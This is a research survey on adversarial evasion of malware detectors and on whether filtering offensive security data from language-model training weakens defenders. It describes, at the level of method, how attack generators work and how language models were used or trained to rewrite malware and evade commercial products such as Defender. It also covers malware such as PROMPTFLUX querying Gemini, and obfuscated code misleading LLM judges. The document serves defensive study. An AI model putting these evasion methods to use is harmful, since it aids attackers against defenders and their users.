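A detector's resistance to the attacks tried so far is weak evidence that it is robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack shows a defence can be beaten, but showing that it is robust requires showing that every possible attack fails. If the best attack tried so far gets 10% of malicious files past a detector, a better one might get 90% past it.

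Athalye and colleagues therefore want every new defence to be tested with an adaptive attack, designed against the finished defence by someone who knows how it works. If the maker then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again with the new version.

### Defences that failed under adaptive attack

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, mostly for image recognition, from a leading machine learning conference in 2018. The makers of all nine claimed some robustness to white-box attackers. Seven of the defences worked by making the model's gradient useless to PGD and similar attacks, which rely on it. The models still had weak spots, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. Attacks designed to get around this beat six of the seven completely and the other partly.

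One of the seven recodes the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, so the model's output jumps instead of changing smoothly. Its makers reported 50% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues calculated gradients using a smooth approximation of the recoding, and accuracy fell to 0%. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each image. The strongest attack its makers ran left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed as "computationally impossible" a stronger attack that would allow for many more random versions of the image. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind, and accuracy again fell to 0%.

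The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training, but adversarial training also works less well if the attack used in training is weak. The developers of the recoding defence combined it with adversarial training, using an attack that missed most of the model's weak spots. They measured 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the recoding.

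By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still beat all thirteen of the defences they examined. Most were no more robust than an undefended model. The researchers behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those behind the thirteenth did not reply.

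Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, which were also available for the original tests. Some makers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had given the attack a goal it could reach without fooling the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already warned against relying on existing attacks with their default settings. Researchers have tuned these attacks against older defences, so the attacks may fail against a new defence even if it is no more robust.

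### An Android detector tested twice

*PAD* (2023) introduced PAD-SMA, an Android malware detector made of two neural networks. One looks for malware, and the other looks for signs that someone has altered the app to evade detection. Both were trained on a mixture of attacks, then tested with 18 adaptive attacks. On a collection of about 23,000 apps, the gradient-based attacks succeeded at most 16.55% of the time. *PAD* also reported that Mimicry, an attack that makes malware resemble harmless apps, succeeded 46.32% of the time.

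Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested PAD-SMA on the same collection. The table gives their attack success rates, with no limit on the number of features changed:

| Attack on PAD-SMA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| New attack, ignoring the second network | 3.32% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, older rounding method | 8.25% |
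| Carlini–Wagner attack, new rounding method | 36.82% |
| Mimicry | 67.20% |
| PGD, new rounding method | 79.90% |
| New attack, aimed at both networks | 94.56% |

The new attack needed to change only about 13 features in a typical app. PAD-SMA also flagged 10.43% of harmless apps, compared with 3.13% for an ordinary neural network, so users would get many more false alarms along with its protection.

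Rounding matters because gradient attacks produce fractional values, while an app either has a feature or doesn't. In the toy detector, rounding can mislead a tester who can change only c, d and e. The attack raises c and e to 0.36 and d to 0.54, which lowers the ransomware's score from 7 to 3.94, just under the threshold. If the tester rounds each value to the nearest whole number, only d becomes 1. The score is then 4, so the detector flags the program and the tester records a failed attack.

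Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead switch features one at a time, starting with the largest change, and check the verdict after each. On the toy detector, their method would add d and then c, for a score of 2, and the program would pass. They would therefore break the same detector that the other tester would call robust.

They also ran each attack for 10,000 steps and tuned it to each detector. In *PAD*, the same type of PGD attack ran for 200 steps and succeeded about 4% of the time, compared with 79.90% in their tests. Small differences between the set-ups may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

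These are feature-space attacks, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not build the altered apps, so real attackers might succeed less often. *PAD* did build apps from three of its own attacks. Of 100 randomly chosen apps, 80 worked in an automated test before any changes, and 65 to 68 still behaved the same afterwards. Many, but not all, attacks of this kind can therefore be turned into working apps.

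Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested detectors that switch between several models to confuse attackers. They trained a varied set of substitute models and submitted only malware variants that fooled enough of them. Their strategies raised evasion rates by up to 50% over earlier ones, on both Android and Windows.

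### What a failed attack proves

The DRMD detector, which its makers trained by reinforcement learning, illustrates how misleading a weak attacker can be. McFadden and colleagues attacked DRMD and six other Android detectors with five black-box attackers. None of the seven had gone through adversarial training, though two of the other six, SecSVM and RAMDA, were designed to be hard to evade. All five attackers had the same pieces of code to add and could submit each app up to 20 times:

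| Attacker | Success against DRMD | Range for the other six detectors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero | 14.5% | 53.6% to 81.3% |
| Random choice | 16.8% | 54.3% to 82.6% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 64.5% to 99.1% |
| EvadeDroid | 34.0% | 69.1% to 85.2% |
| Learned (REPLICANT) | 90.2% | 93.3% to 99.9% |

A tester who had only the first four attackers would conclude that DRMD was by far the most robust of the seven, but against the learned attacker it was barely better than the rest. AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid normally use the detector's scores, and McFadden and colleagues put them at a disadvantage by withholding those scores. Still, a tester who ran them under the same conditions would have overestimated DRMD's advantage over the other detectors.

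The botnet detector that withstood gradient attacks but not a search is a similar example from intrusion detection.

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious, including a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one and an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on its changes. The 16.55% in *PAD* was a result of the second kind, a sign that the gradient attacks were not working properly. That test needs care with malware, though, because the attacker can't change everything. An attacker who can only add content will never beat a sound monotonic detector, no matter how much they add.

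The absence of warning signs doesn't prove much either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences can hide their gradients without showing all five signs. So a checklist can't replace a good attack, though it can expose a flawed robustness test.

### Certificates

A certificate measures robustness without an attack, but only against the changes it covers. Suppose a detector is certified on 60% of malicious files against edits of up to 128 bytes, and the best known attack within that limit evades it on 10% of files. The share of files on which the detector withstands every such edit is between 60% and 90%. A better proof might raise the lower figure, and a better attack might reduce the upper one. Neither figure measures robustness to an edit of 10,000 bytes.

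Attackers can exploit this limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which beat certified image classifiers by making larger changes than their certificates covered. The attack therefore didn't disprove the certificates.

*PAD* calls its method provable, but its theorems concern how close the training attack comes to the best possible attack and whether training converges. They assume that the loss has a certain shape, and the paper's own measurements suggest that this assumption did not fully hold on the dataset where the later attack succeeded 94.56% of the time.

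### Collections of evasive files

A tester with no offensive skill can run a detector on files that have already evaded other detectors. The EMBER2024 challenge set makes this easy by providing malware that antivirus products missed at first. The files come from real use, and every tester gets the same ones. Joyce and colleagues point out that testers can use a small, difficult set to quickly find which detectors do better.

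But the rankings can be unstable. The set contains only 256 Android apps. A detector trained only on Android apps scored 0.24 on these 256 for area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, while one trained on all six file types scored 0.76. When Joyce and colleagues instead measured how often a detector scores a malicious app above a harmless one, the Android-only detector did better, with 91% to the other's 87%.

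The bigger problem is that these files evaded antivirus products, not the detector under test. The detector may have different weaknesses, and the files can't change in response to its verdicts. The set also leaves out malware that fewer than five unrelated products ever recognised, which may include the most successful evasions.

Collections that researchers generate have the same limit. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that variants made to evade one detector generally work less well on others. In tests by McFadden and colleagues, finished variants that had fooled a substitute detector evaded DRMD only 4.2% of the time when the substitute differed from DRMD in design, features and training period. The learned attacker, trained on the same substitutes but allowed to respond to DRMD's verdicts, succeeded 41.1% of the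 time.

The same limit makes it hard to compare PAD-SMA with commercial products. Its makers ran their altered apps through several antivirus scanners, and two did at least as well as PAD-SMA. But the makers had designed the apps to evade PAD-SMA, so the scanners had an easier test.

### Attacks by outsiders

An outside tester can design attacks for a specific detector and has no stake in the detector's success. Outside testers found most of the failures described above. But they need access, and companies that sell antivirus software may be unwilling to share their code. The makers of all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues beat had published theirs or supplied it on request. A tester without the code can still submit files, but may miss weaknesses that a better-informed attacker would find.

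Outside tests also go out of date, because ordinary monthly updates can weaken a detector's hardening. Outsiders can be weak attackers too, so their failure to evade a detector means little unless they have evaded comparable detectors with similar methods.

### Who needs the ability to attack

None of these tests require the detector itself to be able to generate attacks. Its maker doesn't need that ability either if someone else runs the attacks, but the maker then depends on the outsider to find the weak spots. A maker's own results can still be unreliable even if it can generate attacks. *PAD* tested its detector against 18 attacks, none of which succeeded even half the time, but outsiders then evaded the detector 94.56% of the time.

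The evaluator is the one who needs to be able to generate attacks. Even if a detector has a robustness certificate, someone has to check whether attackers can make changes that the proof doesn't cover, as they did when they obtained trusted signatures for malware. If the detector has no certificate, the robustness measurement is only as good as the evaluator's best attack.

A program may be able to do the evaluation in place of a human expert. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented one that builds an attack for each defence from reusable parts, a year after Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each defence needs its own. On ten of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the standard testing tool, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better.

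Language models can also do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack published defences using the original researchers' code. Their strongest agents together broke 37% of these defences and 87% of a simpler set written as exercises. An earlier version of the paper reported a best result of 21% on the published defences.

These programs and agents attacked defences against adversarial examples in general, where an attacker can usually change any part of the input slightly. An evaluator of malware detectors also needs to know which edits leave a program working, because even a perfect search will miss a weakness that none of its edits can expose.

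## How much offensive knowledge an attack generator needs

An attack generator needs four parts: a capability set, which lists the changes it may make; a search rule for choosing which change to try next; a check that the altered program still does its harm; and feedback from the detector, such as a verdict or a score, to guide the search. Not all of these take knowledge of evasion to build or obtain.

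### What each part requires

The capability set requires the most offensive knowledge. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, point out that changing even one byte of a program's code can stop it from working, so someone has to find out which edits leave it working. *Phantomware* describes several generators whose developers chose system functions that they could insert without disrupting the malware. Park and Yener note that attackers who have the malware's source code have an easier time because they can change it before compiling.

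The check can be a test or a restriction on the changes. EvadeML and AIMED, the PDF and Windows tools described earlier, run each variant in a sandbox. REPLICANT, the Android attack tool, only adds code, so the original malware stays intact. McFadden and colleagues also blocked additions that would clash with earlier ones, but they tested their attacks on lists of features rather than rebuilt apps. Operating a sandbox takes little offensive skill, but someone must decide which behaviour counts as harmful.

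Feedback depends on access to the detector, which defenders have to their own.

### What the search learns

Search rules differ mainly in what they keep from one attempt to the next. In its basic form, a genetic search like EvadeML's produces an evasive variant of one file, then starts from scratch on the next.

A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, learns which changes tend to be useful across many files. McFadden and colleagues adapted one from Windows malware to Android. For each change i, it counts the times s_i that the change proved necessary for an evasion and the times f_i that it proved unnecessary. Its estimate of how useful the change is averages

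(1 + s_i) / (2 + s_i + f_i)

which is 1/2 for a change it has never tried. The bandit usually tries the changes with the highest estimates, but some randomness gives the others a chance.

After one round of retraining, the toy detector has weights 3, 4, −1, −2 and −2 and a threshold of 4. If the bandit adds c, then d, then e to the ransomware, the score falls from 7 to 6, 4 and finally 2, and the program passes. The bandit then removes one change at a time. Without c the score is 3 and the program still passes, so c was unnecessary. Removing d or e as well would raise the score to 5, above the threshold. The estimates for d and e therefore rise to 2/3, and the estimate for c drops to 1/3. On the next file, the bandit will probably start with d and e.

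Jurečková and colleagues, who used the Windows version, point out that this kind of bandit treats the changes as independent, so it can't learn that one change is useful only after another.

REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning, so its choices depend on what it has already added to the app. In training, the agent earned 100 points for an evasion and normally lost one for each addition and each failed submission, so it learned to evade detectors with few changes and few queries. It trained for 25,000 attempts, using the default settings of a general reinforcement learning library.

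The agent takes a list of numbers as input and outputs either a decision to submit the app or the position of an item on a list. It uses no language and has no description of what any piece of code does.

### How far random choice gets

McFadden and colleagues also ran an attacker that chose at random when to submit an app and which piece of code to add. This baseline measures how much the list can achieve without a learned search. The table gives results for the matched setting, in which the attacker practises on a substitute with the same design and features as the real detector but different training data. Each attacker had at most 20 queries per app:

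| Search rule | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| MEME, another reinforcement learning design | 89.8% | 5.1 |
| Bandit | 85.6% | 6.0 |
| Greedy | 77.7% | 6.5 |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 10.0 |
| Three other reinforcement learning designs | 58.4% to 63.9% | 10.2 to 13.8 |

An attacker with no strategy succeeded on more than 60% of apps. Learning raised the success rate to nearly 100% and cut queries by almost two thirds.

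Three of the reinforcement learning designs did about as well as random choice. Each had only 1,000 practice attempts and was built for Windows, so longer or better-adapted training might have helped. Still, a sophisticated search doesn't automatically make better use of a list than random choice does.

The random attacker also used REPLICANT's rules for skipping additions that would clash or have no effect, so it benefited from knowledge about how the pieces fit together. Its average doesn't show its poor results against DRMD, where a good search mattered far more.

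Another test varied the length of the list. REPLICANT succeeded 76.6% of the time with 662 changes and 95.5% with the full set. The success rate of AdvDroidZero, which searches through a tree of changes, fell from 51.8% to 34.7%, so a longer list helps only if the search method can handle it.

### Where the list came from

REPLICANT's main list contains 3,143 pieces of code that earlier researchers used software to extract from apps whose developers were not thinking about evasion. The offensive insight was realising that ordinary code lowers a detector's score, that an attacker can transplant it without changing the malicious part, and that it can survive routine cleaning of the input. That took an understanding of both detectors and Android apps. Once Pierazzi and colleagues had shown how to do it, adding a thousand more pieces mostly took computing time.

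A defender who knows machine learning but has never written malware could use the list to run the search against their own detector. McFadden and colleagues leave the design of the strongest capability set as an open problem.

A list that works well against research detectors may also be much less effective against commercial products. Jurečková and colleagues cite a study that combined several Windows generators. The best combination, a random generator followed by a bandit, evaded leading antivirus products 15.9% of the time. Weaknesses in the list, the search, or both could explain the low rate.

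### Language models that rewrite malware

Language models might help supply the changes, because they were trained on a lot of code and can produce edits that nobody wrote in advance. In *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to rewrite malicious JavaScript, the code that runs in web pages. The group's examples date from November 2024, when models were much weaker than today's.

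People wrote a set of rewriting instructions, such as renaming variables or removing unnecessary spaces. At each step, the model applied every remaining instruction to the script. A separate tool discarded any version that behaved differently, and a greedy search kept the version that lowered the detector's score most. On a few hundred scripts, this changed the verdict from malicious to harmless 88% of the time. In one example, 13 products on VirusTotal flagged the original script, but none flagged the rewritten one, even four days later.

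The model contributed by making the changes look natural. Off-the-shelf tools can make similar changes, but in predictable ways that defenders recognise. The model's output was much closer to ordinary code than a popular tool's output was, as judged by a measure of randomness in the text.

Unit 42 then retrained the detector on 10,000 rewritten versions of phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier. Detection of real scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%. This is useful evidence because the test scripts came from real attackers rather than from the generator. But Unit 42 doesn't report how the false alarm rate changed, or whether the same attack still worked on the retrained detector. It also didn't compare the model's versions with ones from an ordinary tool, so the gain may not depend on a language model.

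*LLMalMorph* (2025) tested rewriting on a harder kind of program, Windows malware. An open model with 22 billion parameters rewrote the source code of ten pieces of malware one function at a time, using six strategies the researchers had designed, such as reorganising the code or replacing system functions with equivalents. A person fixed the code whenever it didn't compile. The generator received no feedback from any detector.

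About 73% of the variants (449 of 618) triggered fewer of VirusTotal's products than the original had, which is a much weaker result than evasion. Average detection fell most for the simplest sample, from 72% of products to 41%. For several larger samples it fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, and for others it barely changed.

The researchers also tried three learned detectors, set to flag at most 0.1% of harmless files. Two of them missed all ten original samples, so they could not be used to test evasion. The third, Malgraph, caught four. For one of those four, one strategy got 91% of its variants past Malgraph, but in 15 of the 24 combinations of sample and strategy, no variant got through.

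Many variants had also stopped behaving like the original. The researchers recorded the system functions that each program called, and counted a variant as working if it preserved at least 96% of the original sequence. Among variants that fewer products flagged, an average of about 52% passed this test across the ten samples, ranging from 20% for one ransomware sample to 86% for another. Some of the drop in detection may therefore have come from programs that no longer did much harm.

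For comparison, the researchers ran MalGuise, the search tool that rearranges how control passes between parts of a program. It made one variant of each of the four samples that Malgraph had caught, and three of the variants evaded Malgraph. On VirusTotal, fewer products flagged *LLMalMorph*'s variants than MalGuise's for three of the samples, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while MalGuise did slightly better on the fourth. MalGuise thus came close to *LLMalMorph*'s results, though it uses no language model and didn't need the source code.

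*LLMalMorph* did not retrain a detector on its malware variants, but it gives some idea of how much skill it took to produce them. An expert in adversarial malware did the debugging, but the paper argues that an attacker would need only ordinary knowledge of the programming language, Windows and the relevant software libraries. Newer coding models would probably need less help with debugging.

### A model trained against a commercial product

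Unlike those two projects, Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) trained its language model, a fairly small one with seven billion parameters. Outflank sells attack tools to companies that test their own or their clients' defences. It trained the model to write loaders that evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a widely used commercial product. A loader is a small program that starts another one, here a standard tool for simulated attacks.

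The first of two training stages used about 53,000 examples of step-by-step programming. Of these, 88% were solutions to ordinary programming contests, and the rest were loaders written by a larger language model. Most of the loaders didn't work, and Outflank removed the few that evaded the product so the model couldn't memorise successful examples.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote seven programs for each of 455 prompts, and software graded them. A program first had to compile and then work on a machine without protection. If it passed both tests, the software ran it on a protected machine and gave a reward that shrank with the number and severity of the alerts. This order prevented the model from getting a reward for evasion by writing something harmless.

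The trained model's programs raised no alert just over 8% of the time. Several much larger general models from early 2025 did worse. One produced code that compiled almost as often but worked and evaded detection far less often. In *Training Specialist Models*, the slides for a talk on the same project, Avery (2025) puts the computing cost of the two stages at about $1,350.

Outflank is partly right to conclude that someone could train such a model without knowing how to evade the product. Nobody supplied a list of working evasions, and the feedback came from the product's alerts. But someone who knew the field chose the kinds of technique named in the prompts. Outflank also credits the human-written data used to train the original coding model. Training therefore still drew on offensive knowledge, much of it spread through that data.

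An 8% success rate is low for a single program, but it could be enough for an attacker who can easily produce many programs, or for a defender who wants training examples. Outflank didn't retrain a detector on such examples, so their value for defence is unknown.

### Malware that asks a model to rewrite it

Attackers have tried to create malware that uses language models. In June 2025, Google identified PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that sends requests to Google's Gemini model for new ways to disguise its own code. Google thinks the aim was probably to evade signature-based detection, which a small change to a file can defeat. The malware was still in development or testing, and Google saw no sign that it could compromise a victim's device. Google later described HONESTCUE, a malware family that uses Gemini to generate code that downloads and runs more malware.

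More recent reports suggest that attackers use models more widely. According to Google, AI coding tools have sped up work on malware that changes from copy to copy, and attackers now add decoy code written by models. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes a shift from simple prompting to groups of autonomous AI agents. These reports don't give a success rate against a particular detector.

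*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) covers 405 samples that involved AI in some way, from malware that only borrowed an AI product's name to programs that let a model decide what to do next. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks, and the company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. The rest, about 97%, had appeared only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, mostly because researchers and testers had made them.

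McBroom concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs, so tools that monitor behaviour catch it the same way they catch other malware. This fits the idea of conserved features, since ransomware has to encrypt files no matter how often a model rewrites it. But the count comes from the company that sells the products, and malware that evaded them would probably be missing from it. Analysts also can't always tell whether a model wrote a program.

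### Whether a model has added a new change

The language models in these projects did more than choose from a finished list, but people still set the direction:

| Generator | Source of the changes | Search rule | Check that the program still works | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | Code that researchers extracted from harmless apps | Learned policy | Adds only compatible code | Verdict |
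| Unit 42 | Rewriting instructions written by people | Greedy | Comparison of behaviour | Score |
| *LLMalMorph* | Six strategies designed by people | None | Comparison of system calls afterwards | None |
| Outflank | Prompts that name techniques, and the model's earlier training | Reinforcement learning | Trial run without protection | Number and severity of alerts |

If a person tells a model to replace one system function with an equivalent, the model may choose a replacement that nobody had listed. *LLMalMorph* relied on this to avoid a fixed table of substitutions. The specific replacement may be new, which gives the generator more variety, but the kind of change is already known, so a defender who has assumed that attackers can replace system functions has already allowed for it.

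A new kind of change would be one that the defender's description rules out, such as encrypting many files without registering trait b in the toy example. None of these projects shows that a model found one. Outflank did request innovative techniques in its prompts, but its report doesn't compare the successful programs with known methods, so some of them could have contained a new one without anybody noticing.

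People have continued to find new approaches themselves. In a follow-up to the JavaScript work, Unit 42 describes an attack in which a web page gets its malicious code from a language model and assembles it only when a visitor opens the page. The code arrives from a trusted provider's address, which defeats checks on network traffic. The model writes the code, but Unit 42's researchers devised the delivery method and timing that let it evade detection.

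The lack of a clear example of a model inventing an evasion is weak evidence that models can't do it. The measured experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, two of which had only 7 and 22 billion parameters. Google reports that criminals planned to use an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and believes they developed the exploit with AI. Finding a flaw is a different task from evading a detector, but both require noticing something the defenders missed.

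A defender could test directly whether a language model can invent changes that aren't on the known list. They would first harden a detector against every listed change until a strong search tool almost never evaded it, and then let the model attack it. An analyst could examine any variant that got through to see whether it exploited a gap in the hardening or used a change missing from the list. The defender could then add any new change to the generator's list.

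## What a language model without offensive training data would lose

The argument that filtering weakens defenders has four steps:

1. Robust detection requires a model of the attacker.
2. Modelling the attacker requires the ability to generate attacks.
3. Filtering offensive security content out of the training data removes that ability.
4. A filtered language model is therefore a weak defender.

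Whether these steps hold depends on what the defender wants the language model to do. It might read a program and decide whether it is malicious, produce evasive variants for training a detector, or explain an evasion nobody has seen before so that defenders can respond.

### What each job requires

A language model needs some information about attackers to judge a sample. Given the toy ransomware, it should treat encrypting many files as suspicious and give little weight to harmless traits like c and d, because anyone can add them. It can do this without being able to produce a variant. Incer and colleagues built monotonic detectors from judgements of this kind without generating any attacks, so the second step of the argument fails for judging samples.

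Language models might still be unable to learn one ability without the other. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks, could help test this for software flaws because it separately scores a model's ability to analyse, demonstrate and exploit them. It has validated tests of analysis for 190 tasks and of exploitation for 86. A model that did well at analysis and badly at exploitation would show that a model can have the first ability without the second. Defenders would need a similar benchmark to test this for evasion.

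Producing malware variants is by definition generating attacks. But a filtered model that can program could probably write and run a search like REPLICANT's if somebody gave it the list of permitted changes. Without that list, it would have to work out which edits leave the malware working, and a model that had read about earlier attacks would have a clear advantage at that.

No training data explains an evasion that nobody has seen before, so even an unfiltered model would have to work out the explanation. Suppose ransomware encrypts files but the detector records trait b as 0. To explain this, a model has to identify the mismatch and find the code responsible, which is mostly debugging. Knowledge of older tricks would probably speed this up, since new tricks often resemble old ones, but explaining a finished trick should be easier than inventing it.

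### Experiments on biology and weapons

The best evidence on what filtering removes comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

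The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of biology text. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, within a few hundred steps.

Supplying the content in the prompt was far more effective. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A filtered model could therefore probably use a written description of what attackers can change. However, the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for any non-expert who had the abstract. Applying an unfamiliar technique to a new program is much harder, and the experiment didn't test anything like it.

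Developers can also block this route. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, and the resulting models could no longer use the abstracts properly. Doing the same for security would make it harder for defenders to give the model the knowledge it lacks. It wouldn't stop a determined attacker who has the model's weights, because no safeguard in the study withstood further training combined with text in the prompt.

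Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on tests of general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

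Their results also show that a good filter is hard to build. Of the classifiers they tried, a large language model with written instructions was the most accurate on labelled documents. But when they used it to recheck the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filter no longer reduced harmful knowledge. The researchers suspect that the labelled documents, which were synthetic, differed too much from real training documents.

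Neither experiment removed security content or tested whether a model could detect malware or intrusions. Anthropic's code test measured how well the model predicted code, which is a different skill from recognising malicious code.

### Removing security data from a coding model

The Chinese company Moonshot has made a comparison that does concern security, using Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one that outsiders can download, run and modify). Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced the improvement to security material in two later training stages, removed that material, and kept the general coding tasks.

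Moonshot then tested versions with and without the removal on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% |
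| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

Removing the offensive training data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model was still far better at exploiting flaws than its predecessor, so other improvements added much more offensive ability than filtering took away. Filtering from the start might remove more of that ability, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which may already have learned a lot about security.

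The result fits an objection by Zhuo and colleagues, who argue that offensive ability comes mainly from general reasoning and programming skill. An attacker who understands how a system works can find a flaw and build an attack without having memorised an earlier one. This matters most for obscure software absent from training data. AI agents can also look up missing information while they work. Zhuo and colleagues report no experiment comparing filtered and unfiltered models, but Moonshot's comparison supports their argument when the task is exploiting flaws.

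The objection weakens the argument that filtered models make poor defenders. If a filtered model keeps its offensive ability, the third step of the argument is false, and the model can still generate attacks for a defender. Filtering would then do little to stop attackers or to harm defenders. Someone who thinks filtering is useless against attackers but harmful to defenders has to identify something that defenders need and attackers don't.

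A language model trained without offensive data would plausibly lose factual knowledge. An analyst needs this knowledge to recognise known malware families, match a flaw to its catalogue entry, and understand reports of past break-ins. An attacker with one working method needs much less of it. Filtering the training data could remove many of these facts but leave intact most of the reasoning needed to devise new attacks.

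### What a filtered model might lose as a defender

No study published in 2026 appears to have tested how well a language model detects malware or intrusions after security content was filtered from its training data or unlearned. Several studies offer indirect evidence.

The closest evidence comes from *AGT^AO* (2026), which studies unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model after training. The researchers made a seven-billion-parameter model unlearn hazardous security knowledge, then tested it on computer science. The model scored 50.0 before unlearning, 15.0 after one earlier method and 51.0 after the new method. Each question has four choices, so 15.0 is worse than guessing and suggests that the earlier method damaged the model's ability to answer questions. Careful unlearning can evidently spare related knowledge, but a computer science test is a poor measure of skill at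 malware analysis.

A model that has unlearned offensive data is also a poor substitute for one trained without it. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), researchers can't yet certify that any unlearning method in use has removed knowledge rather than hidden it. If a model could still detect malware accurately after unlearning, it might be using knowledge it was supposed to have lost.

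Even the standard test of hazardous security knowledge contains some material that defenders need. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examined 128 of its questions and judged 20 harmless. One of these is about which command changes a file's permissions, which any system administrator should know. A developer who adjusted a filter until the model scored no better than chance on the test would also remove ordinary knowledge.

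Filtering out one subject can also weaken a model's knowledge of related subjects. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of four small models and measured their loss on the correct answers to exam questions, which is higher when a model finds those answers less likely. The loss rose by 1.24 to 1.39 for medicine and by 0.30 to 0.49 for biology, but barely changed for general subjects. The increase for biology was roughly a quarter to a third of that for medicine, even though the filtering was meant to preserve biology. Defensive and offensive security probably overlap more than biology and medicine do, so filtering out offensive text could weaken defensive knowledge more.

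Some of this damage comes from discarding whole documents, since an incident report may describe an attack in one paragraph and how to detect it in the next. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites evidence that document filters remove good text along with bad, and filters individual tokens instead. It also cites two studies in which models trained on less undesirable content had more trouble learning to refuse requests for it. If the same is true of malware, a model that has read very little malware might be worse at recognising it.

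Filtering out malware itself is a particular concern because an analyst would want a model to have read malware source code. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training data excludes collections of exploits, practical instructions for attackers and malware source code. The report tests the model's offensive ability on 50 hacking challenges, which don't measure what the model loses without that code.

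A team at Cisco tried the opposite of filtering. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, took a general model with eight billion parameters and trained it further on about five billion tokens of security text. The table compares its accuracy with that of the original and of a general model nearly nine times as large:

| Test | Original model | With added security text | Larger general model |
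|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence questions | 62.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% |
| Matching a flaw to its type | 63.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| CyberMetric, general security | 84.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| SecBench, general security | 73.5% | 72.3% | 83.2% |

The added text helped most with matching flaws to catalogue entries, which depends heavily on specialist facts. It didn't help with general security questions, and none of the tests involved detecting malware. The larger model did about as well or better on every test, so general ability can make up for a good deal of specialist training. But the original models were presumably already trained on some security text, so removing all of it could have a larger effect than adding more.

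To test directly what a model would lose, researchers could train two models from scratch on the same data, with offensive security content removed for one of them. They could then have both models judge malware before and after alteration, write attack generators with and without a list of permitted changes, and explain evasions that appeared after their training ended. They could repeat each test with reference material in the prompt to distinguish missing facts from missing skill.

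### Altered code misleads language models

A language model that judges samples is itself a detector that attackers can try to evade. In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) tested three general models, GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 40 functions written in the programming language C, half of which had security flaws. They then disguised the functions using a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run. All the standard measures of accuracy fell significantly. The study is small, newer models are much stronger, and finding flaws is a different task from recognising malware, but both tasks require a model to work out what unfamiliar code does.

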